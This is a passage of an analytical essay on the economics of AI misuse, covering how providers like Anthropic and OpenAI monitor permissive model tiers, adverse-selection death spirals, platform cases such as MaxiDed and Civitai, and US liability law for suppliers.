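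The hit rate, the share of investigations that find a misuser, can be a poor guide to how much misuse a provider's monitoring prevents. Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, models two groups of citizens who decide whether to commit crimes by weighing what they could earn legally against the chance that the police will check them. Persico derives the exact conditions under which crime falls if the police must check both groups equally, even when that means fewer checks on the group with more offenders.

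Dominitz and Knowles (2005) point out in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* that, by Persico's analysis, police who search wherever the hit rate is highest can end up maximising crime. To minimise crime, they should make each extra search where it deters the most people.

For example, suppose the police can search either lorry drivers or car drivers, and the two groups are the same size. Of the lorry drivers, 20% smuggle goods whatever the police do. Of the car drivers, 10% smuggle if the police ignore them, but 2% if the police search them. Searching lorries gives a hit rate of 20% and leaves 15% of all drivers smuggling. Searching cars gives a hit rate of 2% but leaves 11% of all drivers smuggling.

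People who misuse a permissive model could resemble the lorry drivers if most are professionals who expect to lose accounts and open new ones. Those who misuse the strict model may be opportunists who would stop after one warning. If a provider stopped monitoring the strict model because only 1.9% of flags there are correct, misuse might grow. Persico's point applies more to searches of stored logs, which may find misuse only after the model has helped, than to filters that block a request immediately, which prevent harm even when they deter nobody.

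Secrecy can weaken deterrence too. In *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing*, Ichihashi (2023) considers police who can learn how much each citizen would gain from crime. If they learn this secretly, they search only people who will offend anyway. Everyone else can then offend without being searched, so the police deter nobody. If citizens can see what the police know, the police do better by limiting what they learn, so that they can't single out the people with the most to gain.

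This result depends on the police having too few searches to deter everyone. An AI provider can run a classifier on every request, so it is limited instead by the staff time needed to investigate flags. Even so, Ichihashi's model gives a provider a reason to publish its monitoring rules and have someone outside the company check that it follows them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

At first, Anthropic based its new monitoring rule on a model's capability, not on how readily it refused. From 9 June 2026, the company kept prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule covered both the strict and the permissive version, even when customers used them through another company's cloud service. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

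The change affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the new rule overrode those agreements for the two models, and businesses could not opt out.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that spying and extortion campaigns may be detectable only when automated systems compare many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If a system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes the other conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. The company also wanted the data to help reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for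 public use*, so keeping it could benefit some harmless users.

Many businesses objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for misuse across a rolling window of activity and send any flags to the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

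This arrangement suits a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It is less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people under suspicion. Anthropic's real-time filters don't need stored logs, so they could still block individual requests.

Anthropic still requires retention for Mythos, despite Willing's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which gives the current terms, sets a default minimum of 30 days for every version of Fable and Mythos. Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable, the strict model, with zero retention for their own internal work, but the terms offer no such exemption for Mythos, the permissive one.

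OpenAI also links some monitoring to permissive access. By default, it keeps logs of what developers send through its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though it can approve customers for zero retention. Approval for Daybreak does not include approval for zero retention. A customer that uses zero retention with Daybreak's GPT-6 Cyber model must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

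OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this system, in which the customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of misuse and its severity, but they can act on that information. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's policy, but the two companies' designs became more alike once Anthropic announced its own alternative.

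OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. The company must first give the customer written notice, which protects honest businesses but also gives a customer who is misusing the models time to leave.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Providers can also study large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

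Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Their activity was hard to recognise in any single conversation. But Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a small group could identify someone. It may therefore miss a lone misuser with an unusual plan. It is better suited to comparing broad patterns of use on strict and permissive models, or to finding many accounts that behave alike.

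Its privacy protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system on invented medical conversations and showed that an outsider could recover the patient's medical history from up to 65% of them. An outside audit of a pilot in August 2026 did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not rule out their kind of attack.

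### Why downloaded models escape

None of these systems can monitor a model running on someone's own computer, because the requests never reach the developer. A law requiring developers to keep logs for 30 days would not change this, since they would have nothing to log.

If a user rents computing power, the cloud company might be able to help monitor them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers three approaches. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, but critics say this would conflict with privacy rules. They could use automated systems to inspect some customers' activity and keep logs only when there are strong signs of misuse. Or they could look for unusual computing patterns, such as heavy use by a customer searching software for weaknesses. But this may look like ordinary heavy use, and none of these methods would work for models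 run on home computers.

Downloaded models also affect which misusers stay on a provider's permissive tier. As monitoring increases, misusers who can manage with a weaker downloaded model have more reason to leave, so those who stay will increasingly be the ones who need the provider's stronger model. There may be few of them, but they are the misusers the provider has most reason to watch.

### What monitoring costs honest users

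In the running example, more than 98% of the people on the permissive model are harmless. Choosing that model is lawful, and a security researcher may be unable to do the job without it. Even if 59% of flags are correct, about two in five flagged users have done nothing wrong. A provider that immediately suspended every flagged user might lock out a hospital's security team during an attack.

This is a strong argument against automatic suspensions, but not against closer monitoring. Suppose staff review all 1,220 flags, correctly confirm 90% of the 720 misusers and wrongly confirm 10% of the 500 harmless users. They would act against 648 misusers and 50 harmless users, so 93% of the users they acted against would be misusers. They would miss the other 72 misusers. The 50 harmless users would still need a way to appeal, and urgent defensive work may have to continue during the review.

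Confidentiality is harder to protect. Lawyers and doctors have duties of secrecy, and a security tester may have promised not to disclose clients' weaknesses. A provider's logs could contain thousands of such details, including unrepaired flaws, which would make the logs valuable to thieves. Storing the logs with the customer avoids putting them all in one place, and automated review means fewer people read them. Small firms and independent researchers may not have the staff to run such a system, so they could end up with less privacy than a large bank.

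Some experts will give up the permissive model rather than accept monitoring. If a fifth of its harmless users left and all 800 misusers stayed, 9,990 people would lose a useful tool. The share of correct flags would rise from 59% to 64%, but only because there were fewer honest people to flag by mistake. A provider that judged its monitoring by the accuracy of its flags would count this as progress. Providers should also track how many legitimate customers leave or never apply, and ask them why.

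Supporters of monitoring can reply that the alternatives may be worse for the same experts. Without closer monitoring, a provider might close the permissive model, tighten the entry requirements or watch all 1,000,000 users equally closely. A provider can also limit the intrusion. OpenAI, for example, could monitor Daybreak customers more closely only on requests for which they have switched on reduced refusals. It would still need to monitor their other requests to some extent, since a misuser could split a project between the two settings.

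How much monitoring is reasonable also depends on the harm. If a model can help design a biological weapon, missing one misuser could lead to many deaths, and few people could get equivalent help from a downloaded model. Close monitoring is then easier to justify, even if nearly every flag is wrong. For phishing messages, close monitoring mostly burdens honest users, while fraudsters switch to downloaded models that no one monitors.

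## Can a permissive tier survive the users it attracts?

Misusers cost a provider money. Staff have to investigate them, victims may sue, and honest customers may leave after a scandal. If the provider recovers these costs by charging more for the permissive tier, it may set off what economists call a death spiral. Akerlof described this cycle in health insurance, where each price rise drives out the customers who cost least to cover and makes another rise necessary.

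### How Harvard lost its most generous health plan

*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) documents a spiral from start to finish at Harvard University. Harvard used to pay part of the extra premium for its most generous health plan, which gave employees a wider choice of doctors. About a fifth of employees had it. In 1995, to close a budget deficit, Harvard began contributing the same amount for employees whichever plan they chose.

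The table covers the full-time employees who faced the new prices first. The extra cost is how much more they paid each year for the generous plan than for an average alternative.

| Year | Extra cost, individuals | Individuals in the plan | Extra cost, families | Families in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $361 | 18% | $519 | 25% |
| 1995 | $731 | 14% | $1,017 | 21% |
| 1996 | $1,414 | 9% | $2,167 | 14% |

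Harvard's new rule caused the first increase, and adverse selection caused much of the second. People who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less on care than the plan's average, while those who stayed had spent 11% more. The insurer lost money in 1995, raised its premium by about 16% after inflation, and lost money again in 1996. The insurer and Harvard then agreed to discontinue the plan.

Cutler and Reber estimate that the original price was close to efficient, so many employees lost a plan that was worth more to them than the extra cost of providing it. They put the loss at 2–4% of premium spending. Harvard still gained overall because it also bargained premiums down by 5–8%, mostly out of insurers' profits.

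### When a market shrinks and when it vanishes

Einav and Finkelstein explain such outcomes with three curves. Customers are ordered by how much they would pay for insurance, from most to least. The demand curve shows what each customer would pay, and the marginal cost curve shows what each would cost the insurer. The average cost curve shows the average cost of each customer and everyone ahead of them. Under adverse selection, the customers who would pay the most also cost the most, so both cost curves slope downward, with the average above the marginal.

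A competitive insurer that charges everyone the same price has to cover its average cost. If the demand curve is above the average cost curve at every quantity, everyone buys. If the curves cross partway, only the people before the crossing buy. If average cost is above demand everywhere, no one buys, even when every customer would pay at least what they cost to insure.

In the running example, suppose each misuser costs the provider $10,000 a year in liability, monitoring and lost reputation. The total is $8 million, as in the earlier calculation of harm, or $158 for each user of the permissive tier. If half of the other users leave and all the misusers stay, the cost rises to $310 a user.

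Whether harmless users keep leaving depends on how much they value the tier. The table compares two cases. In one, their valuations are spread evenly from zero to $1,000 a year, and in the other, from zero to $500. In each round, the provider charges the previous round's average cost, and harmless users who value the tier at less than that price leave.

| Round | Cost per user (values up to $1,000) | Harmless users left | Cost per user (values up to $500) | Harmless users left |
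|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $158 | 49,950 | $158 | 49,950 |
| 1 | $187 | 42,076 | $229 | 34,202 |
| 2 | $193 | 40,630 | $287 | 27,117 |
| 3 | $195 | 40,305 | $362 | 21,322 |
| 4 | $195 | 40,229 | $547 | 13,822 |
| 5 | $195 | 40,210 | $10,000 | 0 |

If harmless users' valuations range up to $1,000, the price settles at $195 and the tier keeps about four fifths of those users. If they range up to only $500, every harmless user has left by the fifth round. The provider would then have to charge $10,000, but the fraudster in the earlier example values the answers at $200 a month, so he wouldn't pay that either. The cutoff is a maximum valuation of about $620. Below it, no price that harmless users would pay covers the cost.

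The tier that collapsed was worth more to its harmless users than it cost the provider. Those users valued it at about $12.5 million a year in total, compared with $8 million for the misusers. It failed because the provider had to recover the whole cost from the tier's own users at a single price. Harm to victims that the provider never pays for could still make the tier a net loss for society.

### What stops the spiral

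The spiral depends above all on the provider bearing the cost of misuse. If the provider bears only 5% of it, as in the earlier example, fewer than 2% of harmless users leave, even when valuations go no higher than $500. The tier then survives because victims bear most of the cost.

A provider can also spread the cost over all its customers, much as Harvard did before 1995. Divided among 1,000,000 users, $8 million is $8 each. Einav and Finkelstein give an example of how separating customers can undo this kind of sharing:

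| Group | Share of customers | Cost of cover | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk men | 10% | $20 | $30 |
| Women | 60% | $5 | $20 |
| Low-risk men | 30% | $4 | $7.50 |

If an insurer charges everyone the same price, the average cost is $6.20 and everyone buys. If it charges men and women separately, the men's price rises to $8 and the low-risk men drop out, although covering them would cost only $4. Separating a permissive tier from the main product can drive out security researchers in the same way, because they share the tier's costs with misusers instead of with the whole public.

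An identity check reduces the cost directly. The check in the earlier example let in 80 misusers and 34,965 harmless users, which brings the cost to about $23 a user. If users value access at up to $500, the price would settle at about $24, and only about 5% of the harmless users would leave.

The spiral also stops if misusers are as sensitive to price as everyone else. When the same proportion of each group leaves, the average cost stays at $158, so the provider has no reason to raise the price again.

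### A company that sold permission to misuse

Some suppliers have survived for years on revenue from misuse. MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica, rented out servers and advertised which kinds of abuse each one allowed. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to reconstruct seven years of its business.

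MaxiDed offered something close to an open menu with prices. Permission to abuse a server added 40–54% to the median price, depending on the type of server. In the early years many customers never bought this permission, but by the end 66% of all paying customers had bought it at least once.

Some customers misused the cheaper servers that didn't allow abuse. The companies that owned the hardware cut off about 16% of these servers early, compared with 15–23% of the servers that allowed abuse. The comparison is rough because customers rented the riskiest servers for shorter periods, but it suggests that charging more for permission gives some misusers a reason to pose as ordinary customers. A higher price on a permissive AI tier could push misusers to the strict tier in the same way.

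Misuse did not start a death spiral at MaxiDed, because the company passed most of the losses on to others. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if they lost a server, and MaxiDed asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to restore service. The victims of the spam and attacks bore the other losses.

Even so, MaxiDed made only about $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million over the seven years, before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. One reason was competition among the outside merchants who supplied its servers. They offered far more than customers wanted, and only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse ever sold. Another reason was that the operators ran their own file-sharing service on almost $400,000 worth of servers that they didn't pay for. That service, a major hub for child sexual abuse material, made a profit of $4.4 million.

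Noroozian and colleagues conclude that with margins this thin, even slightly higher operating costs might have made MaxiDed unsustainable. Sellers of uncensored AI may be similarly vulnerable if they compete to offer near-identical versions of the same open-weight models. But some businesses built on abuse are very profitable, such as the file-sharing service.

### When payment companies withdraw

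Payment companies can make a provider lose money for being permissive, even when victims can't. Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models and generating pictures, lost its card processor in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships. Civitai had already tightened its rules, but it told users it was still outside the processors' "comfort zone". Civitai later said it had received an ultimatum in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to process payments.

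Civitai responded by developing a separate site without adult content, where people could pay by card. The payment companies had in effect pushed it into offering a menu. Someone who only wants to make landscapes can move to the strict site, while people who want sexual images have to stay on the permissive one and find another way to pay. Much of what they make may be legal, but if the people who leave are mostly harmless, the misuse rate on the permissive site will rise, as in a death spiral.

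The pressure also removed some of the most harmful material. Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted models for making pornography and depicting celebrities.

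Card companies face legal risk of their own. *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM* (McGrady, 2026) reports that a US federal judge ruled in July 2026 that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites. A card company earns only a small fee on each payment, so the risk of one such lawsuit may outweigh what it earns from a permissive site.

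Cloud companies can withdraw too. OctoML, which had generated images for Civitai, ended the relationship after reports that users were making images that could count as child pornography, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Liability insurers could apply similar pressure by excluding AI misuse from their policies. The provider would then pay claims its insurer used to cover, which would bring its cost per misuser closer to the $10,000 in the example.

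These withdrawals matter less to services that can find other suppliers. MaxiDed had dropped PayPal by early 2018, but it had added eight cryptocurrencies a few months earlier. Websites that remove the clothes from photos of real people have also proved hard to cut off. The European Union's ban on such AI systems took effect on 2 December 2026. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found that nine of the ten most visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October and still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. They have survived even though their users are presumably far more likely to be misusers than those of a general chatbot.

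### What insurance remedies would mean for AI

Harvard could have kept its generous plan by subsidising it. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) reports that Massachusetts contained similar problems in its insurance for state and local employees by subsidising premiums proportionally and managing the most generous plan tightly. The state paid 85% of the extra premium for that plan. If an AI provider paid the same share for its permissive tier, users would pay about $25 instead of $158, and only about 5% of harmless users would leave, even with valuations up to $500. The subsidy would also help misusers, so it makes more sense for customers who have passed a check.

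Cutler and Reber prefer risk adjustment, in which an employer pays more to plans with sicker members and less to plans with healthier ones. Judged by age alone, members of Harvard's cheaper plans were about 20% healthier than those in the generous plan. Harvard could have adjusted its contributions for this gap, so that the difference in price reflected the plans rather than their members' health.

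Risk adjustment is harder to justify for AI. Sick people need care, so compensating the plans that attract them is reasonable. But a fund that paid AI providers for each misuser would reward them for attracting misusers. Payments based on something harmless, such as how many security professionals a provider serves, would avoid this. Reinsurance, which covers only very large losses, could protect a provider from a single ruinous case. But Cutler and Reber warn that reimbursing insurers for costs after they occur gives them less reason to control those costs. An AI provider with reinsurance might likewise do less to prevent the worst misuse.

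Governments often deal with adverse selection by making everyone buy insurance. Low-risk people then can't leave, so the spiral can't start. Einav and Finkelstein show that a mandate always helps in the simplest model, but can do harm when insurance has administrative costs, because some people must buy cover that costs more than it is worth to them.

For a refusal menu, a mandate would mean giving everyone the same model. If all 1,000,000 users had the permissive model, the 1,000 misusers would cost the provider only $10 per user, which could solve its pricing problem. But at the success rates used earlier, 500 misusers would succeed instead of 420. If everyone had the strict model, only 100 would succeed, provided none left for an uncensored model, but 49,950 harmless users would lose the answers they wanted.

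A uniform minimum standard would leave more choice, because every provider would have to refuse certain requests but could set its own rules for the rest. In insurance, a minimum level of cover stops companies from luring healthy customers away with very thin contracts. A minimum for AI would similarly make a cautious provider less likely to lose customers to a rival that helps with anything. However, Kireyev and Vitorino's results suggest that uniform moderation could also strengthen the big proprietary providers.

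A minimum standard works only if regulators can check whether providers meet it. The EU's ban allows sexual images of people who have consented, and the undressing sites mostly just ask users to confirm they have consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using anyone's photo without permission. None rejected it because of its content, but that doesn't prove they would have accepted a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with donated photos of real people.

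## Who should be liable when misuse gathers on permissive models?

A fraud victim would naturally sue the fraudster, but victims often can't find him, and he may have spent the money. The company whose model helped him is easier to find and usually richer. Making that company pay would compensate victims, but it would also affect how companies run permissive models and whether they offer them.

### Negligence and strict liability

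Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually define that failure as skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was.

In the running example, the 800 misusers on the permissive tier cause $8 million of harm a year. Suppose a filter would cost the provider $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of that harm. The provider has reason to buy the filter under either negligence or strict liability. Once it does, it owes nothing for the remaining $5 million of harm under negligence, but owes the full amount under strict liability.

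Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that negligence and strict liability can both lead companies to take enough care, but only strict liability makes them weigh the remaining harm when deciding how much of a risky activity to carry on. If the tier earns $4 million a year after the cost of the filter, the provider will keep it open under negligence and close it under strict liability.

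Closing the permissive tier is better for society if honest customers value it at little more than they pay. But if they get $6 million of value beyond the price, the tier does $5 million more good than harm. Strict liability would still lead the provider to close it, because the provider would pay for all the harm but couldn't collect all the benefit. The problem is worse for security research, because fixing a flaw also protects people who never paid the provider.

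### Companies too poor to pay

Liability has less effect on a company with little to lose. Suppose a startup sells access to an uncensored model that leads to $5 million of harm a year. The startup has $500,000 that a court could seize, and it pays its annual profits to its owners. A filter would cost $300,000 of those profits and prevent $3 million of the harm.

Under strict liability the startup won't buy the filter, because the remaining $2 million of harm would still bankrupt it and the owners would lose the $500,000 either way. Under negligence the startup wouldn't be liable if it bought the filter, so the owners would spend $300,000 to save $500,000. If the filter cost $600,000, they wouldn't buy it under either rule.

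Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) argues that people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause tend to take too little care and do too many risky things. A government could require sellers of permissive models to carry liability insurance, which would give victims someone to collect from and insurers a reason to check the sellers' safeguards. But a seller who hides abroad can ignore that requirement.

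Misusers are usually the hardest people of all to collect from. This is the main economic argument for suing the provider instead.

### When liability makes a provider exclude misusers

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform with some customers who harm other people. A typical case is a social network that sells advertising to both honest businesses and fraudsters. The platform can keep harmful customers out by raising its price, or it can spend money to find and block them.

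Whether a higher price works depends on how much victims can recover from the harmful customers themselves. The threshold is:

threshold = (harmful customer's gain − safe customer's gain) ÷ (harmful customer's chance of doing harm − safe customer's chance)

Suppose a year's access to a permissive model is worth $3,000 to a fraudster, who is certain to cause $10,000 of harm, and $2,000 to a security researcher, who will cause none. If the fraudster expects to pay his victims more than $1,000, access is worth less than $2,000 to him, so a price of $2,000 will exclude him and keep the researcher. If he expects to pay less than $1,000, he will outbid the researcher, and any price that excludes him will exclude the researcher too.

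When victims can recover nothing from the fraudster, the provider has to find and block him. But he pays $2,000 a year like every other customer, so without liability, the provider would lose money by looking for him. It will look only if it expects to owe his victims more than $2,000.

Hua and Spier find that holding a platform liable for all the harm can be excessive. In the example, blocking the fraudster would save the provider $8,000, which is $10,000 in damages minus the lost $2,000 subscription. Society would gain only $7,000, because their model counts the fraudster's $3,000 as a benefit. The provider would therefore spend too much on catching fraudsters. The best liability would be $9,000, which would reduce the provider's saving to $7,000. But few people would count the profits of fraud as a benefit. If we ignore the $1,000 that the fraudster keeps after paying for access, full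 liability gives the provider the right incentive.

A platform that sometimes blocks safe customers by mistake loses their payments, which makes it less willing to look for harmful ones. Hua and Spier conclude that liability may then need to be higher. But in their model, even safe customers can do some harm, so the public gains a little when the platform wrongly blocks one. The public could lose if the blocked customer were a security researcher who might have repaired a flaw that affects thousands of people, and higher liability would make such mistakes more common.

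Liability also matters less in their model when the victims are the platform's own shoppers. Shoppers pay less for goods they expect to be dangerous, so the platform already has a reason to remove bad sellers, provided shoppers understand the risks and can see what it does about them. Most victims of AI-assisted fraud never bought anything from the provider, so they can't put this pressure on it.

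Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify a broad legal shield for platforms, which can profit from bad actors and use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Both points apply to companies that host AI models, since misusers pay for subscriptions and the largest providers already run classifiers on requests. They do not apply to a developer whose model people have downloaded for free.

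### Can customers agree to weaker protection?

A provider might avoid liability through its contracts. For example, a business could accept a cheaper permissive model and agree to take responsibility for anything its users do with it. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) explains how such agreements can make products less safe, even though both sides choose them.

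Suppose an accident with a power tool costs its owner $10,000, and the maker can fit a $20 safety part that buyers can't see. With the part, the careful half of buyers have a 1% chance of an accident and the other half have a 3% chance. Without it, everyone's chance is half a percentage point higher.

A maker that compensates every injured buyer will fit the part, because it saves $50 in expected claims. It must add $220 to the price, $20 for the part and $200 for the average buyer's claims. A rival can offer no compensation, leave out the part and charge $220 less. Careful buyers who switch to the rival face an expected loss of $150 but are still $70 better off. Careless buyers would face an expected loss of $350, so they stay with the first maker, which now has to add $320 to the price instead of $220.

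Careful buyers end up with a tool that lacks a $20 part worth $50 to them. They know the rival maker has no reason to fit the part, but they buy from it anyway to avoid subsidising careless buyers. Low-risk drivers end up with too little cover in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model for the same reason. In Choi and Spier's competitive market, makers offer too little compensation and therefore take too little care. Forbidding buyers to waive the maker's liability can make society better off.

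The argument for forbidding waivers is stronger for AI misuse than for tools. A tool buyer who gives up protection mostly risks his own injury, while a business that accepts a permissive model with weak safeguards puts strangers at risk. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) found that when the riskiest customers also gain the most from a product, even after allowing for their accidents, the seller disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. Misusers may be customers of this kind, since they want answers that stricter models refuse and other people suffer the harm.

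But a ban on waivers could remove useful choices. Choi and Spier cite work by Walter Oi, who showed in 1973 that product liability can make a market worse when buyers value safety differently, because sellers can no longer match the product to the buyer. A bank's security team may need a model that is unsuitable for the public, and may have excellent controls of its own. A sensible rule could let the bank and the provider divide the cost between themselves, as long as victims can still claim from either.

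### What sorting adds

Sorting strengthens the case for liability because it makes harm easier to foresee and targeted precautions cheaper. A provider that knows 1.58% of its permissive users are misusers can't plausibly claim it didn't expect some of them to commit fraud. It can also check only the 50,750 permissive users instead of all 1,000,000 users.

Suppose a check costs $20 a year per user and stops half of the misusers it covers. As before, misusers succeed five times as often with the permissive model, so assume that each causes $10,000 of harm on that model and $2,000 on the strict one. The check would prevent about $79 of harm per user on the permissive model and about 21 cents per user on the strict one. A court that compared costs with benefits would find the provider negligent for omitting the check from the permissive model, but not from the strict one.

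Under this test, a rival that gives all 1,000,000 users the permissive model could leave out the check without being negligent, even though its product does more harm. The same check would prevent only $5 of harm per user there, because misusers make up a much smaller share of the users. The table compares four products, assuming that misusers kept off the permissive model use the strict one.

| Product | Successful misusers | Harm | Harmless users who want the permissive model but can't use it |
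|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive model for everyone | 500 | $10 million | 0 |
| Open menu | 420 | $8.4 million | 0 |
| Gated menu | 132 | $2.6 million | 14,985 |
| Strict model for everyone | 100 | $2 million | 49,950 |

A provider that offers a menu should not fare worse than a rival that is permissive to everyone. If it did, providers could reduce their liability by mixing misusers back in with the public. Strict liability avoids this problem, since the rival would pay $10 million and the provider with an open menu would pay $8.4 million. A negligence rule can avoid it too if courts consider which products a company could have offered. For example, the rival could have made a strict model the default and let people who needed the permissive one choose it.

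The provider with a menu could still be in a worse position in court. American plaintiffs who claim a design is defective often have to show that a safer one was feasible, a requirement that Hylton (2013) lists among the parts of product liability law in need of reform. When a company sells both a strict and a permissive version, the plaintiff can point to the strict one as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The company would have to answer that the strict version doesn't meet the needs of security researchers, which is why the permissive one exists.

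If a provider becomes liable once it knows its misuse rate, it has a reason not to measure that rate. Hua and Spier mention a similar criticism of European law, that it discourages platforms from looking for illegal content by protecting them from liability for content they don't know about. Courts can reduce this incentive by judging a provider on what a careful company would have found out.

The strongest objection to liability is that more than 98% of the people on the permissive tier are harmless. A provider that fears lawsuits may close the tier to all of them, and the misusers may move to sellers whom no court can reach. In the earlier example, closing the tier cut successful misuse by 79% when most of its misusers gave up, but by only 5% when nearly all moved to an uncensored model. The case for liability is therefore weak for phishing messages, which a downloaded model can write,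 and much stronger for dangerous help that only the provider's model can give. It is also stronger when the provider has ignored a warning about a particular customer, because acting on that warning would not have affected anyone else.

### What happened when cities went after gun dealers

Gun sales offer some evidence of what happens when authorities target the suppliers linked to the most misuse. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms reported in 2000 that about 1% of dealers were the source of more than half of the crime guns that investigators traced to a dealer. That figure suggests that a few rogue shops supply criminals.

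But those dealers also sold more guns than others, which accounts for part of the concentration. If they made 30% of all sales and supplied 55% of the traced guns, their guns would turn up in crimes 1.8 times as often as the average gun. That would still be worth investigating, but the difference is much smaller than it seems when 1% of dealers supply 55% of crime guns. Similarly, a popular AI provider may account for most known misuse even if its users are no more dangerous than other providers' users.

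In the late 1990s, Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover officers to buy guns in ways that should have made an honest dealer refuse, and then sued dealers who sold to them. Webster and colleagues (2006) counted the guns that police recovered from criminals within a year of their sale, before and after the stings. The number fell abruptly by about 46% in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but did not change significantly in Gary.

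The stings and lawsuits happened at the same time, so Webster and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. They also measured only new guns. Some criminals may have bought older guns instead, so the fall in Chicago doesn't mean that 46% fewer criminals were armed.

In the AI equivalent, investigators would ask companies for access while making a criminal purpose obvious. A lawsuit could then rest on what a particular company agreed to do, which is better evidence than the number of misusers among its customers. However, someone turned away by an AI company may be able to download a model for free, whereas a criminal turned away by a gun dealer still has to find a gun.

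### When American law holds a supplier responsible

American courts can hold people liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. For example, a man who lends his car to a drunk friend may have to pay for a crash the friend causes. Courts developed the rule for physical things such as cars and guns and may not extend it to AI. If they did, liability would depend on what the provider knew about the particular customer. Choosing the permissive model would be weak evidence, since it raises the chance that a customer is a misuser only to about 1 in 63 (1.6%). A flag from the provider's own detector, if the detector is accurate, would be much stronger evidence, since it raised that chance to 59% in the earlier example.

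Victims can also argue that a supplier was an accomplice. Three recent US Supreme Court cases have made this argument hard to win. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of an attack by the Islamic State sued social media companies that had failed to remove the group's accounts. The court ordered the dismissal of the suit because the companies had treated the group like their billion other users and had not encouraged it.

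The court followed the same reasoning in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion. The court had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified those dealers, and the manufacturers sold through independent distributors and offered everyone the same terms. The court also refused to blame the manufacturers for making rifles that cartels like, because many ordinary customers buy the same rifles.

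The opinion contrasts these suppliers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the court held in 1943 to be an accomplice. An average doctor needed at most 400 small morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 tablets of twice that strength every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders, even after federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

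In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, a case about whether an internet provider was liable for its subscribers' piracy. Music companies had sent Cox, which had about six million subscribers, 163,148 piracy notices over about two years. In that time Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Cox because, according to the opinion on FindLaw, a provider is not liable just for knowing about piracy. It must have encouraged the piracy or offered a service tailored to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but objected that the majority had closed off other grounds for liability without explaining why.

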